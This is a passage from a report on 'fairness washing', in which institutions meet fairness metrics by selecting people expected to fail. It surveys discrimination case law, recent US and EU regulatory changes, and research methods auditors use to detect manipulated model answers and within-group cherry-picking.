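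If a stronger woman lost to one of the 33 and claimed discrimination, the university would reply that it can't have discriminated against women by admitting a woman. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this reply in *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996), where a 56-year-old had lost his job to a 40-year-old whom the age discrimination law also protected. The Court held that the test was whether he lost the job because of his age. The stronger woman could argue that the university ranked men from the top but took some women from the bottom because it needed a lower figure for women. A man with her prospects would not have faced a reversed ranking. The argument is good in theory, but it appears to be untested.

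The closest comparison for the 33 is *reverse redlining*, the practice of targeting a protected group with harmful loans. Some American courts have treated it as discrimination even though the borrowers got the credit they asked for. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that some lenders still target women with predatory products such as subprime loans. One of the 33 could argue that the university offered her a harmful place because she was a woman. She would need the prediction in her file, evidence of why the university picked her, and some loss, such as tuition debt.

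A rejected man with a 30 per cent chance of graduating could complain that the university gave places to applicants with almost no chance, all of them women. His best evidence would be the university's own forecast that those women would fail. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled for a man whom a public nursing school had refused because of his sex.

Disparate impact is easier to illustrate with an employer, because Title VII allows both kinds of claim. Suppose the same figures came from a hiring test with one pass mark for everyone. The women's selection rate starts at a fifth of the men's, and hiring 33 women who will fail raises it only to about 27 per cent of the men's. The women would therefore meet the first step of a claim, even though precision is equal for both groups. At the second step, the employer would have to defend its test as a way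 of finding capable workers, despite having hired 33 women because it expected them to fail.

If the employer instead hired 400 more women it expected to fail, the selection rates would match at 50 per cent and the first step would become much harder. A 1982 case shows how much protection matching rates give an employer.

### Connecticut v. Teal

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state welfare department had provisionally promoted four Black employees, including Winnie Teal, to supervisor. They did the job for almost two years. To keep it, they had to go through a selection process that began with a written test, and all four failed it.

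Connecticut had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to soften the effect on Black candidates, whose average score was 6.7 percentage points below that of white candidates. Black candidates still passed at only 68 per cent of the rate for white candidates. Federal guidelines generally treated anything under 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the *four-fifths rule*. The four employees sued in April 1979, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and wasn't related to the job.

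More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action programme, though the state disputed that description.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
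| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |

Connecticut argued that the "bottom line" was a complete defence because Black candidates were ultimately promoted at a higher rate. The trial court agreed, the appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court ruled for the employees by five votes to four.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to classify applicants in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race or sex. The four employees were entitled to compete on job-related criteria, and the promotion of 11 other Black candidates did not give them that chance. Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. Brennan also accepted that a balanced workforce can sometimes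 help an employer rebut a charge of *intentional* discrimination, but Connecticut was using the balance to excuse a barrier rather than to show its intent.

In his dissent, Justice Lewis Powell said this confused two theories. He argued that because a disparate-impact plaintiff proves her case with group figures, the employer can answer with group figures too. The employer had promoted 22.9 per cent of Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of white ones, so he thought that finding an unfavourable impact on Black candidates meant ignoring reality. He also predicted that public employers with little money would abandon tests and hire by quota. In *Affirmative Action after Teal*, the legal scholar McConnell remarked on the unusual line-up, with the liberal justices stressing individual rights and the conservatives dissenting.

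Powell has a point about proof, since the employees did rely on a group statistic to bring their claim. But his view would let an employer keep a useless test indefinitely, provided it made up for the test's effect by favoring other people of the same race.

### How far Teal carries over

Under *Teal*, treating some women well doesn't excuse treating others badly. The Court relied on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which a city made women pay more into their pensions because women on average live longer. The Court held that fairness to women as a class couldn't justify unfairness to an individual woman. A university that points to its equal graduation rates makes the same kind of argument as Connecticut, but on weaker facts, because the people Connecticut promoted had passed the test and the state expected them to do the job.

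The case doesn't, however, create a right to be ranked by merit. Powell noted that Title VII doesn't require merit hiring, and the majority didn't dispute it. A rule that ranked both men and women out of merit order might be foolish but not discriminatory. If an employer passes over a stronger woman for a weaker one, it breaks within-group order, but the stronger woman has a discrimination claim only if sex was a reason for the decision or a practice with a disparate impact excluded her.

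The employees could also point to a separate test that ended their candidacy. In a footnote, Powell observed that an employer could avoid the ruling by folding test scores into one overall decision and then selecting minority candidates in proportion to their numbers. Connecticut would have needed to promote only about seven Black candidates instead of 11. Models that combine many facts into one score often work this way. Since 1991, Title VII has required plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that causes the impact. If they can show that a process can't be separated into parts, however, they may challenge it as a whole. The court would then look at the final selection rates, and an employer that has balanced them by deliberate error will appear to have no disparate impact. The rejected woman would have to prove disparate treatment instead.

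### Why the honest alternative is also risky

A university or employer that wants to close a gap honestly would lower the threshold for the group with the lower selection rate. If it had been holding women to a stricter standard than men, using the same threshold for both ends that discrimination. But equalising a metric often requires different thresholds for different groups, which are hard to defend under American law.

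The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to the reporting of candidates' scores as percentiles within their own racial group. Setting different thresholds for different groups on a written exam clearly breaks this rule. Courts have not settled whether every model that scores job applicants counts as a "test".

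*Ricci v. DeStefano* limits what an employer can do after it sees the results of a selection test. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave promotion exams to its firefighters, and no Black candidate scored high enough to be promoted to the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had expected promotion sued. The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) held, by five votes to four, that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a statistical gap alone is not enough. The Court linked this standard to the 1991 ban on adjusting scores. It added that if New Haven used the results and was then sued for disparate impact, the city could defend itself by showing that discarding them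 would have made it liable for disparate treatment.

The Court left employers more freedom when they design a test, before anyone knows who will pass. They can look for better measures of ability, or set one lower cut-off for everyone, with much less risk than if they changed results for one group.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Those universities treated race as one factor among several, so an explicit racial threshold would be even harder to defend. The ruling did not concern sex. A public university that treats men and women differently must offer an "exceedingly persuasive justification". This test is demanding, but less strict than the test for race.

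None of this favours the university's plan, which also selects people by sex. The 1991 ban on altering results would apply to an employer that secretly hired 33 weak women as well as to one that openly lowered the women's cut-off. The secret employer would be harder to catch, because a male applicant would have no written threshold to use as evidence and a regulator might stop looking after seeing equal success rates. The law therefore gives an employer worried about being caught some reason to prefer the secret method, which is worse, even though it permits neither.

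EU law leaves more room for what it calls *positive action*, but not for a free choice of thresholds. The Court of Justice has drawn the lines in a series of cases about public employment:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each man individually and could decide in his favour.
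- In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a scheme that reserved at least half of certain training places for women, partly because men could train elsewhere.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave professorships to sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men.

A university that admitted women with a 40 per cent chance of graduating while rejecting men with a 50 per cent chance would have difficulty defending this under *Abrahamsson*, though it might argue that it had added places and taken none from men. A university that chose women because it expected them to drop out would have no comparable argument, because positive action has to compensate for disadvantage or help the under-represented sex, and this plan works only if the women selected fail.

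### American federal policy since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability while leaving disparate-treatment liability in place. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that such liability violates equal treatment because it pushes organisations to rebalance outcomes by race. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), the order told agencies to make enforcement a low priority, revoked presidential approval of certain Title VI regulations and instructed the attorney general to begin repealing or amending them. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

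In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, calls the order a misunderstanding of the law and says it pressed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so a job applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

The law has changed most in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, those rules had stated for almost fifty years that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The CFPB removed that language in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new text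 states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, which the bureau had already stopped using in supervision and enforcement. The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Lenders had an honest alternative to fairness washing in *special purpose credit programmes*, which could extend credit to disadvantaged groups on terms that would otherwise count as discrimination. Rouzer reports that the same rule prohibits some of these programmes.

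Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such suit.

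Other agencies have moved in the same direction:

- In January 2026, the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then decide such claims without agency rules to guide them. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under that Act in 2015, and HUD can't undo the ruling.
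- In June 2026, the transportation department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. If these are the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, the rule would lose its official source, though courts could still use the arithmetic.

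Some states still follow the older approach. On September 17, 2026, 14 attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment, education and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The executive order had already asked the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

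If a decision-maker deliberately selects people because of their sex or race, expecting them to fail, that is disparate treatment, and these changes don't protect the decision-maker. The changes matter more when software produces the same pattern without anyone knowing. A rejected borrower might argue that a model with a different rule for each sex is disparate treatment regardless of what its developer knew. If that argument fails, she would have to claim disparate impact, which in lending now means either persuading a court that the federal regulator has misread the statute or relying on state law.

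### Rules written for automated decisions

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before it is used, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit centres on the *impact ratio*, which the auditor calculates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

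impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

This is selection-rate parity written as a ratio, and it has the same weakness. On the university's figures, the ratio for women starts at 0.2, rises to 0.27 on the washed route to equal precision and reaches 0.6 on the honest route. An employer with those numbers could reach 0.8, the level in the four-fifths rule, by selecting any 300 more women. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.2 and still comply, although anyone who wanted to sue under another statute could use it as evidence.

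The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how AI systems are developed and used but sets no fairness ratio. It classes most systems that decide university admissions, screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as *high-risk*. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce those biases, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

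A cherry-picking model could pass a careless review under the Act because its group statistics look good. But the technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for and the main design choices. A developer whose software maximises profit subject to equal precision should have to state that in the documentation, and an informed reader would recognise the danger.

Under the original Act, these duties were to begin applying on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as admissions, hiring and credit. The date in force for a particular system can be found in the amended text. Ordinary discrimination law applies to these systems regardless of that date.

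### Deception as a separate ground

The university reports a true figure to create a false belief, and legal systems differ on whether that is enough for liability. Some offences require a false statement. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 in three loans said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first. The Supreme Court held that the federal crime of making false statements to influence certain financial institutions doesn't cover misleading but true statements. Under a similarly worded law, a regulator who asked only for graduation rates would have trouble prosecuting a university that reported them correctly.

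The university does make a false statement if it certifies that it "applies the same standard to men and women". A broader federal statute also punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from the government by a "trick, scheme, or device", though courts usually require a duty to disclose the fact. Whether there is a case can therefore depend on what the regulator's form requires the university to state.

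Investors have better protection against half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main American rule against securities fraud, but that omitting facts can violate it if the omission makes a statement misleading. A listed bank would risk liability if it cited equal repayment rates as proof of fair lending but hid how it had equalised them. Shareholders would still need to prove that the omission was important, that the bank acted at least recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

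Consumer law is broader still. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. In 2016 DeVry University, a for-profit college, agreed to a $100 million settlement after the FTC challenged its advertisement that 90 per cent of graduates seeking work had found jobs in their field within six months. According to the FTC, the figure counted some people who already had those jobs before they graduated. The FTC has little power over genuine non-profit universities, though state consumer laws may reach them. In the EU, a commercial practice can be misleading even when its information is factually correct. Once the relevant duties apply, the AI Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for answering authorities' requests with misleading information.

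### The closest documented conduct

In 2020 Wells Fargo adopted a policy that at least half the candidates interviewed for many well-paid jobs should come from under-represented groups. In May 2022 a former executive, Joe Bruno, told *The New York Times* that managers had interviewed such candidates for jobs they had already promised to someone else. The bank paused the policy, and shareholders sued, alleging that it had misled them about its commitment to diversity. Wells Fargo denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $85 million to settle.

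As in the university's plan, the bank allegedly selected people who were not expected to succeed in order to satisfy a count. But the interviewees had no chance because the bank had already filled the jobs, not because they were weak candidates. The settlement paid investors who said the bank had deceived them, not the interviewees, and it left no ruling on whether the interviews were discriminatory.

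The National Football League's "Rooney Rule" requires teams to interview minority candidates for head coaching jobs. In 2022 one such candidate, Brian Flores, sued the league and several teams, alleging among other things that the New York Giants interviewed him after choosing another coach. The Giants denied it. In August 2025 a federal appeals court let Flores pursue claims in court instead of in the league's arbitration, but it did not decide whether any interview had been a sham.

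American regulators have acted against companies accused of designing a required process to fail. Employers who sponsor certain foreign workers for permanent residence must first advertise the job and show that no qualified American worker is available. The Justice Department accused Facebook of steering these jobs to visa holders by leaving them off its careers website and accepting applications only by post, so that almost nobody applied. Facebook settled in 2021 for up to $14.25 million, and Apple settled similar allegations in 2023 for up to $25 million. Neither company admitted breaking the law. The department treated the conduct as discrimination against the workers who were kept from applying, even though the recruitment had produced the required paperwork.

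In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor on public works in Philadelphia had promised to meet a target for disadvantaged businesses by buying supplies from one. Instead, it paid the business a small fee to pass invoices through. The contractor argued that this wasn't fraud because the state got the painting it paid for. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions, holding that fraud doesn't require an intention to cause financial loss. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that won public money with a false account of its fairness, even if every loan performed as expected. But the contractor had lied about what the disadvantaged business did. In a fairness-washing case, the reported metric would itself be correct, so prosecutors would first have to find a false or misleading statement accompanying it.

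## Evidence an auditor needs and how to check that it is genuine

Cherry-picking happens within one group, so an auditor who suspects the university of it has to compare women with other women. The auditor needs a record of every applicant, including those the university rejected. The table lists what to ask for, starting with the least revealing item.

| What to ask for | What it lets the auditor see |
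|---|---|
| Group totals | The fairness metrics and the size of the gap between groups |
| Individual decisions | Who got in and who didn't, and whether the reported totals add up |
| Group membership | Which applicants to compare with one another |
| Scores | Whether the university followed its own ranking |
| Input features | Whether that ranking makes sense, and how an independent one would differ |
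| Later outcomes | Which of the admitted students graduated |
| The rule's change history | When the rule changed, and whom the change let in |

The records should cover everyone who applied in a given period, not a sample chosen by the university. The input features should be the ones the university had when it made each decision, because within-group order depends on each woman's chance of success given what the university knew then. A poor first-term grade shows that an admitted woman struggled, but the grade did not exist when she was admitted. Interview notes count as input features if they influenced a decision. The auditor needs both the model's original prediction and the final score, because fairness software may have changed the prediction to produce that score.

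Auditors can easily overlook the change history. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) analyses updates that change a model without changing the audited metric, so a steady metric doesn't show that the rule stayed the same. At the university, a dated history would separate the 100 women whom the old rule admitted from the 33 whom the new one added. An auditor who compared the two lists might need little statistical analysis.

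### What group totals leave out

Group totals can be enough to show that a gap exists. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) describe a 2021 Dutch investigation of an algorithm used to detect fraud in childcare allowance claims. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only each group's confusion matrix, but its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. The ratio that New York City requires employers to publish is also calculated from group totals.

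Totals can't show cherry-picking, however, because two rules with the same totals can select very different people. The table below compares two invented colleges, each with 200 women applicants. It includes outcomes for the women the colleges rejected, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Women admitted | 100 with a 60% chance | 75 with an 80% chance, 25 with no chance |
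| Women rejected | 100 with a 20% chance | 25 with an 80% chance, 75 with no chance |
| Admitted, graduate | 60 | 60 |
| Admitted, drop out | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected, would have graduated | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected, would have dropped out | 80 | 80 |

College A admits women in order. College B gives 25 places to women who are certain to fail and turns away 25 who would probably have graduated. Every metric in this report's tables is the same for both colleges because the metrics use only the last four rows. Those totals give only one point per college on an ROC plot. College A's point lies on its ROC curve and College B's lies below its own, but the auditor needs individual records to draw either curve.

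Incomplete individual records also cause problems. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models. One predicted reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and the other predicted which of 221,702 people in New York had public health insurance. The simulated auditor only had to measure the gap between racial groups, which is easier than looking for cherry-picking.

- **Small samples.** When the true gap in the reoffending model's predictions was 7 percentage points, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group as the disadvantaged one. With 500 people, a quarter did.
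- **Blank entries.** The researchers deleted 1 per cent of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important features. Only 72 per cent of the resulting estimates fell within the range that complete data gave.
- **Synthetic data.** Organisations sometimes protect privacy by sharing artificial records that imitate the real ones. These understated every gap the researchers tested, and one well-known generator produced apparent parity whatever the truth was.

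Samples and synthetic data leave out most or all of the people an auditor needs to examine for cherry-picking. A random tenth of the 1,000 women applicants would include about three of the 33 whom the university admitted because it expected them to drop out. A synthetic file would include none, because it contains no real people.

An organisation may object that full records would breach applicants' privacy. Zaccour and colleagues found that an organisation can safely publish totals with a little random noise added, and that the noise rarely misleads anyone about the gap. But they want such totals to supplement individual records, not replace them. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and protects privacy mainly when auditors publish their results, rather than by withholding data from auditors.

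### The outcomes nobody observes

Even complete records lack outcomes for rejected applicants. The university knows how the 1,000 men and 133 women it admitted did, but it doesn't know how the 867 women it rejected would have done, including the 200 it passed over to admit the 33. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

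*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing outcome. In the first, the outcome exists but nobody has recorded it. For example, a patient whom no doctor tested either has the disease or doesn't. In the second, the outcome exists only if the person is selected. A woman who never goes to university neither graduates nor drops out, so an auditor who asks how she would have done is asking about a hypothetical outcome.

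Without further assumptions, the university's true positive rate for women could be anywhere from 8 to 100 per cent, because we don't know how many of the 867 rejected women would have graduated. If none would have, the university admitted every woman who would have graduated and the rate is 100 per cent, while if all would have, it is 8 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can still be learned about accuracy and fairness from such data.

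A university that kept to a threshold would have outcomes only for women above it, but the suspected cherry-picker also has outcomes for 33 women from the bottom of its ranking, all of whom dropped out. Since the auditor already knows how these women did, the auditor only needs to show that some of the women the university passed over had a better chance of graduating. This takes much less precision than estimating a true positive rate.

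### Four ways to fill the gap

| Method | What the auditor does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent score | Predicts how rejected women would have done, using the results of admitted students | The file contains everything that influenced both admission and success |
| Random trial | Has the university admit some women by lot whom it would otherwise reject | The university treats them like other students, and there are enough of them |
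| Near-threshold comparison | Uses women who only just got in to judge those who just missed | There was a real cut-off, and women on either side of it were alike |
| Outcomes elsewhere | Follows rejected women to other universities | The other universities are comparable, and the women they took resemble those they didn't |

An independent score is usually the most practical choice because the auditor can build one from existing records. It relies on an assumption called *selection on observables*. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains that if this assumption holds, the auditor can treat the outcomes as *missing at random*, meaning that among people with identical files, those selected and those rejected would on average have done equally well.

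The assumption fails when staff act on something that isn't in the file, and a score trained on the people they admit can then be too high or too low. Suppose that interviewers notice promise that the file doesn't record, and admit the women who have it. A score trained on those women will be too optimistic about rejected women with similar files, and an honest university may seem to have passed over strong candidates. Now suppose that staff use private knowledge to pick 33 women who are sure to drop out. A score trained on them will predict that nobody with similar files would graduate, when about one in six of the bottom 700 would.

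A score is also based on little data where the university has admitted few people. *Beyond the Training Distribution* warns that past decisions can remove from the data the groups that unfairness harms most. In this case, the auditor has results for women at the top and bottom of the ranking but none in the middle. The university has admitted many men with middling files, so the auditor could use their results, but only by assuming that the same grades mean the same thing for women. That assumption fails if, for example, schools mark girls more harshly.

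A random trial avoids these problems. If the university admitted 50 of the 200 passed-over women by lot, about 25 would graduate, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 18 or above 32. A result in that range, compared with none out of 33, would settle the matter. But the trial would take years, and about half of the women in it would drop out, some perhaps in debt, so the university should tell them they were chosen by lot. It should also keep a list of them, because a trial breaks within-group order on purpose, and a later auditor who didn't know about it could mistake it for cherry-picking. Trials can't be used for some decisions. For example, a court can't jail people by lot to collect data.

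An easier check is to compare women just above and just below the admission cut-off. If the cut-off is rank 100 and seven of the ten women ranked 91 to 100 graduated, most of those ranked 101 to 110 probably would have too. The auditor can learn little this way about anyone far below the cut-off, but that hardly matters because the women just below it have the strongest complaint. A single clear case of one of them being rejected while another woman almost certain to fail was admitted violates within-group order. Because ten women are so few, the auditor may have to combine data from several years. The method's main weakness is that it relies on a ranking the university itself produced.

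The fourth method works best where records show how rejected applicants did elsewhere. A borrower whom one bank rejects may get a loan from another, and credit files then show whether she repaid. But the applicants whom other institutions accept are probably stronger than those whom nobody accepts, so their results make the rejected group look better than it was. Standards also differ, so a degree from a less demanding university is weaker evidence that the applicant would have graduated from the one that rejected her. The women in the middle of the ranking who graduated elsewhere would still be persuasive evidence, although a woman's later success doesn't show what her chances looked like when she applied.

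### Why the auditor needs a separate score

If the university's own scores are honest estimates of success, an auditor can use the simpler check of whether it admitted the women with the highest scores. But scores trained to satisfy a fairness metric may not be honest estimates, because the training optimizes for the metric as well as for accuracy.

Suppose that such software gives a score of 60 per cent to each of the 133 women on the washed route and 25 per cent to each of the 867 others, and that the university admits everyone above 50. Its decisions follow the scores perfectly. The scores are also calibrated, since 80 of the 133 women graduate (60 per cent) and 220 of the 867 would have (25 per cent). An auditor who checked the order and the calibration would find nothing wrong, because neither check detects differences among women with the same score. The 133 women scored at 60 per cent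 include 100 whose average chance was 80 per cent and 33 who had none, and the 867 scored at 25 per cent include 200 with an even chance.

The example is invented, and real scores would rarely be so crude. But Goethals, Favier and Calders found in experiments that several standard tools for reducing bias reorder people within groups, so the auditor can't assume that a fairness-trained score has kept the original order.

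The auditor's score should predict whether students graduate, not whom the university admitted, so that it doesn't inherit the problem. The auditor should build it from the original file, leave out the university's final score, and train it without a fairness requirement. The auditor should also settle the method before looking at who got in, so that nobody can say it was tuned to produce an accusation. The score should then be tested on students not used in training, separately for men and women, since it can predict well overall but badly for one group.

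The auditor can check its own score against the university's original predictions. If those predictions rank the 33 women at the bottom, agree with the auditor's score, and differ from the final scores, the auditor has found where the order changed. If the auditor's score disagrees with both, the likelier explanation is that one of the models is poor or that the university knew something the auditor doesn't. A weak independent score will make a rule that selects people in order of predicted success look as if it doesn't, so the auditor should report how well the score predicts alongside any finding.

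### Checking that the evidence matches real use

An audit depends on genuine evidence, and an organisation can falsify any of that evidence. The university in the example hasn't, so it would pass most checks for false evidence. The checks are still worth doing first, because an auditor can't learn about real decisions by testing false records.

An auditor can compare a company's answers with facts the auditor already has. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has privately collected cases with known correct answers. The auditor sends these cases to the company's model and checks whether it selects equal shares of each group and whether it is right about as often as a good model would be. Answers that a company has altered to look fair tend to be less accurate, so too many mistakes are a warning sign. The researchers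 prove that the auditor must keep this knowledge secret, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always pass.

Even then the protection is partial. In tests on American employment data and photographs of celebrities, a dishonest company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The audits covered 100 to 5,000 cases, and larger ones prevented this only when the task was easy, such as judging whether someone in a photograph was smiling. On harder tasks, even good models make many unintended mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate a similar number from every company. The researchers add that a one-time audit can't stop a company from changing its model afterwards.

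Private knowledge of outcomes helps against cherry-picking because an independent score requires it. Counting wrong decisions doesn't help much. If the university achieves equal precision honestly, it gets 240 of its 1,000 decisions about women wrong, admitting 120 who drop out and rejecting 120 who would have graduated. With fairness washing, it gets 273 wrong. An auditor who has to allow for ordinary prediction errors could easily miss a difference of about three percentage points.

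A second approach is to get the same information from two sources and compare them. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies only on a company's special interface for auditors can't detect answers altered to meet the fairness threshold, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor also needs a source that the company doesn't control or can't easily adjust for the audit, such as what ordinary users see. Researchers who compared TikTok's official data feed with its public site during the 2024 European elections found that the two didn't match.

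The two sources needn't match perfectly. The researchers simulated a company whose model selected women at 24 per cent of the rate for men, far below the 80 per cent they required. An auditor with one source wrongly passed the company once it had altered about 32 per cent of the relevant answers. A second auditor, who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checking, had a 70 per cent chance of catching the same manipulation, even though the second source didn't record gender. The auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2 per cent accuracy. Wrong guesses cause some innocent mismatches, so the auditor raises the alarm only when there are more than guessing errors would explain. The check is worthless if the company supplies the estimate of those errors, so the estimate has to come from an independent source, such as a census.

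For the university, the second source might be a national register of students, or the offer letters that applicants received. The auditor could check a sample of names from the admissions file against the register, and a sample from the register against the file. This would confirm that the 33 women enrolled and left, but it would not show why the university chose them.

Neither approach deals with a company that shows the auditor one model and uses another later. Verma and colleagues calculated how much unfairness this can let in when the two models have to agree only on the cases the auditor checked. If the auditor chooses those cases as well as possible, the company can still widen the gap in selection rates by at least

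(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *B* is the number of cases checked, *s* is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Take two groups of 1,000, with half of each selected. The company could select the 500 rejected people in one group and reject the 500 selected people in the other, so *N* is 1,000. After a check of 200 cases it could open a gap of 80 points, and after 900 cases, still one of 10.

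These are worst cases because they assume a model that can change any decision without affecting the others. Ordinary models are much less flexible. When the researchers used a simple model on COMPAS data, the company could change very little once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. Larger audits reduced the scope for change in all their experiments, but in theory some remains unless the auditor checks nearly all the relevant people. The result applies to one-off audits, and the researchers suggest repeated audits and monitoring after deployment as improvements.

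An auditor looking for cherry-picking can largely avoid this problem by asking for the log of the university's actual decisions, because there is then no unseen model to worry about. The log covers only past decisions, though, so finding no cherry-picking this year doesn't show that next year's admissions will be free of it.

Some companies will refuse to reveal individual decisions because a rival could use them to copy the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose a compromise in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. The auditor submits one person from each group, say a woman and a man, and learns only whether the model treats them alike and, if not, which one it favours. The auditor uses many such answers to learn a *bias probe*, a function that describes where the model treats the groups differently. A more robust version guards against altered answers by asking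 about several similar people and taking the most common answer. This works if similar people normally get the same decision and the company alters fewer than half of the answers.

In a test on COMPAS data, each reply had a 40 per cent chance of being false. The error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the company did not manage to hide its unfairness in any of five runs. With a rival method that tries to reconstruct the whole model, the error rose from zero to 0.074, and the company hid its unfairness in one of five runs.

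This protects well against false answers, but it is poorly suited to detecting cherry-picking because the auditor compares women with men and never directly compares two women. The more robust version may make cherry-picking even harder to detect. If the university admits one weak woman and rejects several others like her, a majority vote treats her admission as an error and discards it. An auditor should accept this kind of access for measuring a gap between groups, but insist on individual records for checking the order within a group.

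Finally, an organisation may offer an explanation of its rule in place of the records. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), examined companies that use a simple model to explain a complicated model's decisions. They prove that if the complicated model treats groups unequally, even an honest explanation will generally understate the gap, because the simple model never copies the complicated one perfectly. Suppose the complicated model selects 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another. In both groups, the simple model selects 90 per cent of the people the complicated model selects and 10 per cent of those it rejects. The simple model's selection rates are then 50 and 34 per cent, so the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20.

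An auditor can't treat every understated gap as a lie. One detector compares the explanation's errors across groups. These errors are similar across groups when the explanation is honest, but differ when it was built to mislead. How well the detector works depends on how much difference the auditor allows. For one model of COMPAS data with a real gap of 21.4 points, an explanation showing no gap could pass under a loose limit. With the limit halved, the fairest-looking explanation that could pass still showed a gap of 10.7 points.

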